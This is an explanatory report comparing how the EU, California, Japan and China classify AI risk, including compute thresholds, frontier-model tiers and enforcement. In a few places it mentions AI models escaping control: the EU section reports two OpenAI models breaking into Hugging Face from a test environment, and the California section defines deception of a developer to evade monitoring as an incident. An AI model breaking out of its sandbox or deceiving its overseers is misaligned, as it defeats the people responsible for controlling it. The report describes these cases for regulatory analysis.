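# How Japan and China classify AI risk, and whether either has a tier for general-purpose or frontier models

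## What it means to sort AI by risk

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) puts heavier legal duties on AI that could do more harm, and lighter duties or none on the rest. Japan, China, the European Union and California all describe their policies as risk-based, but their rules differ greatly, largely because they sort different things.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and has separate rules for models that can do many tasks. California's law of September 2025 applies only to companies that train the largest models. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, a framework law with no fines, in May 2025. China has no single AI law. According to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, by the law firm DLA Piper, its rules are spread across laws, regulations and mandatory standards, each for a particular kind of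 AI technology or service. Whether Japan or China has an equivalent of the European or Californian rules for powerful models therefore depends on what counts as an equivalent.

### Classification and grading

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the science, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

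Classifying AI means sorting it by the kind of risk or use involved. For example, Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks), malfunctions (unreliable answers, or an AI system escaping human control) and effects on society, such as lost jobs. They don't rank these risks in that list. Grading AI means ranking it by how serious its risk is. A draft Chinese standard of July 2026 has five grades, which the business publication China Briefing translates as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major.

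The Chinese draft combines the two operations, classifying and grading. Suppose a hospital uses one chatbot to tell visitors how to find a ward and another to suggest drug doses to nurses. The draft classifies AI by scenario and by task. Both chatbots belong to the healthcare scenario, but their tasks differ because one generates content and the other supports a decision. These categories don't establish which chatbot needs more care. To grade them, an assessor has to judge how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. The dosing chatbot gets the higher grade even if both make mistakes equally often, because a wrong dose can kill someone.

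A government can truthfully say it regulates AI by risk without ranking AI systems, because rules can sort risks into types without grading them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a Chinese national standard, lists 31 types of safety risk. A model passes the standard's test for safe output if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers contain none of the 31, and the test gives every type equal weight.

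### Use, service and model

Rules also differ in whether they sort uses, services or models. Hiring and surgery are uses of AI. A chatbot that anyone can open in a browser is a service to the public. That service runs on a model, the trained program that produces the answers. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of the product around it, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

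Chinese officials make similar distinctions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a plan for writing AI standards, divides the industry into a basic layer (computing power, algorithms and data), a framework layer of development tools, a model layer and an application layer. The 2025 standard on generative AI, by contrast, covers services that use generative technology to provide text, images, audio, video and other content to the public.

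One model can fall under all three kinds of rule. Suppose a company trains a large language model and uses it to run a public chatbot. It also licenses the model to a recruitment firm, which uses it to rank job applicants, and to a medical supplier, which builds it into a tool for planning surgery. A rule about uses applies to the recruitment firm and the medical supplier, but may not require anything of the company for the model itself. A rule about services applies to the company as the chatbot's operator. A rule about models applies to the company as the developer, possibly before it has any customers.

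What a law classifies also determines what it misses. Rules for public services don't cover a model that its developer uses only in-house, say to write code or do research, and a list of risky uses may not cover it either. California addresses this by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Rules for general-purpose models would miss a dangerous narrow tool, such as a program that only designs toxins.

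### General-purpose, foundation and frontier models

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude, for example, a model that only transcribes speech, however much computing power went into it, because it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks.

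"Foundation model" means nearly the same thing as "general-purpose model." *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Bengio and colleagues define it as a type of general-purpose model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. The paper proposes a similar definition that includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under either definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones are released.

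Relative definitions capture what people worry about, but they are hard to write into law because a company about to start training cannot know how its model will compare with rivals' models a year later. Legislators have tended to prefer a fixed number, which a company can check in advance but which becomes outdated. To account for this, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

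### Training compute

The usual number is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training sets. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it.

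Two of the Commission's examples show that a smaller model can take more compute to train if it processes more text. Under the formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many, takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Only the second model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to presume that a model generating language is general-purpose.

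The thresholds for the most powerful models are much higher. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models, if training it takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold for frontier models is 10²⁶. By the formula, a dense model with 100 billion parameters passes the EU threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A model could pass California's with, for example, about 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens.

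Many models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so putting the full parameter count into the formula overstates the compute. Developers can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 percent.

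Deciding which compute to count is more contentious than adding it up. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers checking whether a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold should include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. They may leave out the compute used for safety testing and for training the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns by imitating a stronger one. The second exemption seems generous, because distillation is meant to pass on the stronger model's abilities with relatively little compute.

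Compute serves as a stand-in for danger, but the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists its practical advantages: there are accepted ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and outsiders who run computing facilities may be able to check it. However, better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and the figure doesn't show how many people will use the model or for what. The California report concludes that a compute threshold may work best as an easy first filter for identifying companies that deserve a closer look.

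Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from using more inference compute, the computation a model does while it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that imposes a duty based on inference compute. A developer can therefore reach frontier performance while staying under a training threshold. The absence of a compute threshold in Japan and China is also weak evidence that they lack a tier for frontier models, because a government could define its top tier by tested capability instead, and that might work better.

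### Degrees of legal force

The texts in which Japan and China deal with AI range from acts of parliament to advice, and six degrees are worth keeping apart.

A statute, which a legislature passes, ranks highest, but its duties can be weak. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the only direct obligation that Japan's statute puts on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. An administrative measure is a rule that a ministry or regulator issues and companies must obey. China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, are administrative measures.

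China's Standardization Law, the *中华人民共和国标准化法* (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2017), divides national standards into two kinds. Companies must follow mandatory standards, coded GB, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended standards, coded GB/T. The State Administration for Market Regulation's rules for managing national standards, the *国家标准管理办法* (2022), require a standard to be mandatory if its technical requirements protect health, life, property, national security or the environment, or meet basic needs of economic and social management. *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* (Chen and Liu, 2024) argues that a mandatory standard is not itself law, but a set of technical requirements that gets its force from the statute ordering companies to follow it.

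Committee documents rank below the national standards. TC260, the national committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, also issues technical documents and practice guides in its own name. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the practice guides as non-binding practical guidance from the committee's secretariat. Voluntary guidelines, such as those Japan's government published for AI businesses in 2024, rank last. Japan's general texts on AI are at the two ends of this scale, while China's AI-specific rules are mostly in the middle.

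### How a recommended standard can bind

GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but Chinese companies often have to follow them in practice, mainly because of filing. Certain AI services in China must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, by registering and completing a safety assessment. TC260's technical document of February 2024, also called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, directs providers who file to assess themselves against its criteria and submit the report. The recommended standard of 2025 grew out of that document and also supports filing, testing and evaluation. Most of its requirements use the word "shall". A provider that disregarded the standard would struggle to produce an assessment the regulator would accept.

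China Briefing reports that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with a binding law, such as the Cybersecurity Law. It adds that state-owned enterprises may write a standard into their tenders before any law requires it.

A more formal route is for a law or regulation to cite the standard. In *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws*, Tang and Wu (2026) argue that standards can properly supply the definitions and methods that a new law lacks, using a recommended standard on classifying and grading data as their example. But this route seems to be little used. 郗 and 柳 (2026) reviewed China's cybersecurity laws, regulations and departmental rules and found few citations of standards, mostly of a few mandatory ones. The pressure to follow a recommended AI standard therefore comes mostly from the regulator's habits, which makes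 it real but hard to measure. The American research centre CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, was unsure how enforceable its stricter parts were, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### A test for a general-purpose or frontier tier

A tier is a defined class of AI systems, services or models that carries duties which others do not bear. From this follows a test in two parts. A jurisdiction has a general-purpose or frontier tier if an official text

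- (a) defines a class of models by their generality, capability or training compute, and
- (b) attaches duties to that class.

"Official" covers legislatures, ministries, regulators and the standards committees that work under them, but not companies making voluntary commitments. "Duties" covers whatever developers in the class are told to do in the text, whether or not it is enforceable. Legal force is a separate question, considered only after a text meets the definition.

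California clearly meets the test. It defines its class by both generality and compute, and developers in that class must, among other things, publish a report when they release a new model. The Chinese ministry's 2024 plan for AI standards does not meet (b). It has a separate heading for large models and anticipates standards for training and deploying them, but it does not require developers to do anything.

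The 2025 standard on generative AI is a harder case. It fails on (a) because it defines its class by the kind of output and the audience. Its requirements apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public, whatever the model's size or versatility. A quick reader could still mistake it for a general-purpose tier, because it has a whole chapter of requirements for models, including regular checks for hidden backdoors. It also has more practical force than many texts that would pass.

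## The EU's and California's tiers for risky uses and powerful models

Most of the EU's rules on AI are in one regulation, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone some duties and lighten others.

The amended Act bans some practices, puts strict duties on high-risk systems and milder disclosure duties on systems such as chatbots, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. These groups overlap, although people often draw them as a pyramid with four levels of risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system, and applicants must be told that they are talking to a machine. The chatbot probably also runs on a general-purpose model, whose developer has separate duties.

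Most duties fall on "providers", the Act's word for those who develop a system or model and put it on the market under their own name. "Deployers", who use AI systems in their work, have fewer. The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency duties |
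| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions; the marking duty for content generators released before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans certain AI practices, whatever technology is behind them. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, to exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty, or to score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may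 not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone whether someone will commit a crime, and they may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

The two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works and the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. A rule about uses can therefore apply to a tool with many uses, such as an ordinary image generator, which can be illegal because it lacks adequate filters. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to produce such material.

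Prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can become high-risk through the product it is part of or through a list of uses.

On the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. That law must also require an outside body to check the product before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route, so a component now qualifies only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger qualifies, but software that only shortens waiting times doesn't, unless its failure could hurt someone. Under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules also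 no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, much as the original Act left cars and aircraft to their own legislation.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which fall into eight areas. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The other three are critical infrastructure, law enforcement, and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. In employment, the list includes software that filters applications or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss, but not a tool for booking meeting rooms. In finance, it includes credit scoring of individuals but expressly excludes fraud detection.

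Even a listed use can escape under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act accepts four grounds:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

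A program that sorts job applications by language might qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants wouldn't. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning before release, show it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

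A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity. Before sale, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For listed uses, the provider generally does this itself, and outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems.

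Before using a listed system, some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. Most were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that will supervise companies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing that only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly,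 although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies some reason to release systems early and then change them as little as possible.

### Transparency duties

Article 50 requires disclosure, whatever the level of risk. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deployers must also tell people when they use emotion recognition. 高 gives the example of a shop that would have to put up a notice if its cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements.

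Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. According to 高, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling.

Providers and deployers of an AI system outside these groups, such as a spam filter, have almost no duties under the Act. They have to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus, they had to "ensure" a sufficient level of it.

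### General-purpose models

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models meets the two-part test for a general-purpose tier because it defines a class of models by their generality and sets duties for that class. The high-risk rules don't meet the test because they apply to products based on their purpose, whether or not those products are built on a powerful model.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative criterion, which is that the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI) notes that the Commission's earlier working paper had suggested 10²². The final threshold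 exempts more models but is still low, since 10²³ FLOP is typically enough to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The criterion isn't decisive. A model above the threshold may fall outside the tier if it lacks generality, and one below it may still qualify if it can do many things well. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

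Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering such things as the model's design, training data and energy use
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

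Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary, as long as they publish the model's parameters and don't charge for it. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the changes. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than that, so the duties mostly stay with the original developer.

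The Commission also treats a model that hasn't been publicly released as being on the EU market if its internal use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own large model and used it only on its customers' loan applications could be a provider. A laboratory that used a model purely for its own research probably wouldn't have these duties.

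### Models with systemic risk

Within its general-purpose tier, the Act has a higher tier for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The test is therefore relative, like the industry's definition of a frontier model. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that a model meets the test. This seems sensible, because it gives developers a number they can calculate and leaves the regulator some discretion.

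A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue in the notification that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A capable and popular model could therefore enter the tier even if its training compute was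 low.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and misuse. According to the European Commission, systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights and safety, as well as loss of control over the model.

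### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also sets deadlines for incident reports, which the Act requires only "without undue delay". The deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through ten days for a death, to 15 days for serious harm to people's health.

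Some of the Code's commitments concern how a company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The provider must also describe these roles in its safety framework and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

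Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show by other adequate means that it meets the underlying duties. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. The Omnibus describes the codes' legal effect as limited and notes that they grant no presumption of conformity. In practice, the Code is probably the easiest way to comply, which makes it more influential than its legal status suggests.

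The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order providers to correct problems through its AI Office. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

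The Omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and some other fields. One regulator can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model behind it. For these systems, the Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders.

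The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, before those requests, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

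In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had recorded, how these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. According to Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. This worry is reasonable, because a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP works only if somebody can check the figure.

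### California's frontier tier

California's law, SB 53, is much shorter and covers much less. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have imposed stronger duties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI policy. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53, which follows that report, as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

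The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties than other frontier developers.

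The law is concerned with catastrophic risk. The State of California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. That work includes storing a model and using it internally, as well as building and releasing it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

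- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes many serious harms. A model that slowly spread bad medical advice to millions of people could do more damage than a single attack and still wouldn't count.

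Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, use outside evaluators, protect the model's parameters from theft and respond to incidents. They must review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

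All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of what outside evaluators contributed.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, provided that the deception occurs outside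 a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the authorities or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to whoever uses it. Other employees, such as an engineer on an unrelated team, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

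Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and can be sought only by the state's Attorney General. That is a small sum for the biggest companies, and a public lawsuit may worry them more. On 15 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A state can also bring such a case under general law, so the suit isn't necessarily a test of SB 53.

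### Attempts at a federal override

Congress could replace SB 53 with a national rule, but it hadn't done so by early December 2026. Two drafts show how it might do so.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 is such a law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

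Senate negotiators then worked on a stronger text, which Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and voter surveys suggest that concerns about AI and data centres contributed, so the next Congress may want different terms. Either draft would still leave the United States with rules aimed at advanced models. The House draft in particular resembles SB 53, as it would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. Its main effect might be to put a frontier tier like California's into federal law and prevent the states from adding to it.

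### Uses and models, or developers

The EU regulates both uses of AI and the underlying models, while California's SB 53 regulates only the companies that train the largest models. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a frontier model that turns out to reject older people. In the EU, the screening tool is a high-risk system, and from December 2027 its provider will have duties on data, testing and human oversight. SB 53 doesn't apply to the employer, and it doesn't require the model's developer to manage this discrimination, which isn't a catastrophic risk. Other Californian laws may cover the discrimination.

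California's narrow focus has an advantage for models that only their developer can use, because SB 53 covers internal use. The EU's duties centre on models that providers place on the market, although the EU's two-week notice can fall due during training.

The regulators' powers differ even more. The Commission can evaluate a model and restrict its sale, whereas under SB 53 no Californian agency approves models or sets safety standards for them. The state lets each large developer write its own framework and then holds the company to it. Brookings, an American think tank, says the idea is to start with structured transparency and build up evidence for future regulation. A company may write a weak framework and still comply with it. Journalists and rivals would at least be able to see a vague framework, which is more transparency than most countries offer.

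The maximum fines also differ. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million for breaching the EU's general-purpose rules, compared with up to $1 million for each violation in California.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Both systems use training compute to identify the most powerful models. Critics object mainly that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell to a third of its previous level every year, developers in 2026 could match the abilities of a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, including the dangerous ones, using only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

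Computation used to run a model adds to the problem because it improves results without raising training compute. SB 53 does, however, count reinforcement learning after the initial training toward training compute.

Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. No single number can solve both problems, because raising it would exempt unremarkable models but also let through more models that are efficient and dangerous, and lowering it would do the reverse.

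Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter, and that governments can revise it. On this view, what happens after the filter matters most, and the EU's law is better designed for that than California's. The Commission can add a capable model below the threshold to the tier, and a provider can argue for removing an unremarkable one above it. The European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

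SB 53 has neither of these corrections. The law does not cover a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations, however capable those models are. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact.

The EU has been slow to use its power to revise the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Omnibus amended dozens of the Act's provisions in July but left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged.

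The defence of thresholds is therefore sound in principle, but it depends on regulators revising them. An outdated threshold probably does less harm in Europe, where the threshold is low and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California's threshold is ten times higher and its law has no similar provision, so the more likely mistake there is to miss a dangerous model.

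## Japan's AI Promotion Act: a law without risk categories

Japan's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act, has no list of high-risk uses like the EU's and no tier for powerful models. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025. Parts of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. As of December 2026, the Act bans no practices and sets no fines, although a government panel outlined a bill in late November that would add penalties.

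The Act mainly encourages AI. A November 2025 Cabinet Office summary explains that Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and that many Japanese people were anxious about it. The summary presents the Act as a supplement to the criminal code and industry-specific laws, which still apply when someone uses AI.

### What the Act covers and requires

The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" as technology needed to substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, and technology for the information systems that use it to turn inputs into outputs. This definition covers both spam filters and GPT-5. The Act does not subdivide the technology by purpose, danger, generality or training compute, so it fails the first part of the test for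 a general-purpose or frontier tier.

The Act does sort people and organisations, giving separate responsibilities to the national government, local governments, research and development institutes, businesses and citizens. The business group includes anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in their own business. It therefore covers both a company that trains a large language model and a bakery chain that uses AI to forecast bread sales.

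Under Article 7, businesses should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The official translation uses the softer "endeavor to cooperate" only for research institutes and citizens, though the Future of Privacy Forum uses it to describe businesses' duty. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the Act doesn't specify what cooperation involves or penalize refusal.

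### How the government can intervene

Article 16 contains the closest thing to a regulatory power. Under it, the government collects information about AI in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It then gives guidance, advice or information to institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

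Suppose an image generator becomes popular for making fake nude pictures of schoolchildren. Officials could study the cases, ask the company how its filters work and advise it to strengthen them. If the company ignored the advice, officials couldn't fine it under the Act. The police could still investigate crimes, and other regulators could enforce their own laws.

The phrase "other necessary measures" leaves some doubt about how far the government could go. *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these measures and suggests that businesses may want to avoid prompting the government to use them. The phrase probably doesn't allow serious sanctions, since the advisers whose work preceded the Act believed that rules affecting citizens' rights need clear limits.

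The Act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which is made up of the entire cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies. Its membership gives AI policy a high political rank. The Headquarters drafts the national AI plan and coordinates the ministries. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies and, where particularly necessary, ask companies and others to cooperate. However, it isn't a regulator like the EU's AI Office and can't order a developer to correct a model.

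At its first meeting, a 20-minute session in September 2025, the internal affairs minister mentioned the concern that humans could lose control of AI, according to the official minutes.

The Act requires the government to review how the law is working, taking account of international trends and social and economic changes, and to act on the results if necessary. It sets no deadline for this.

### Why Japan relied on existing laws and voluntary measures

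The AI Strategic Council's *Interim Report* explains the reasoning behind the Act. A study group under the council wrote it after interviewing companies, experts and local governments. The report describes alternatives in the EU, which has four levels of risk and rules for general-purpose models, and in the US, where an executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

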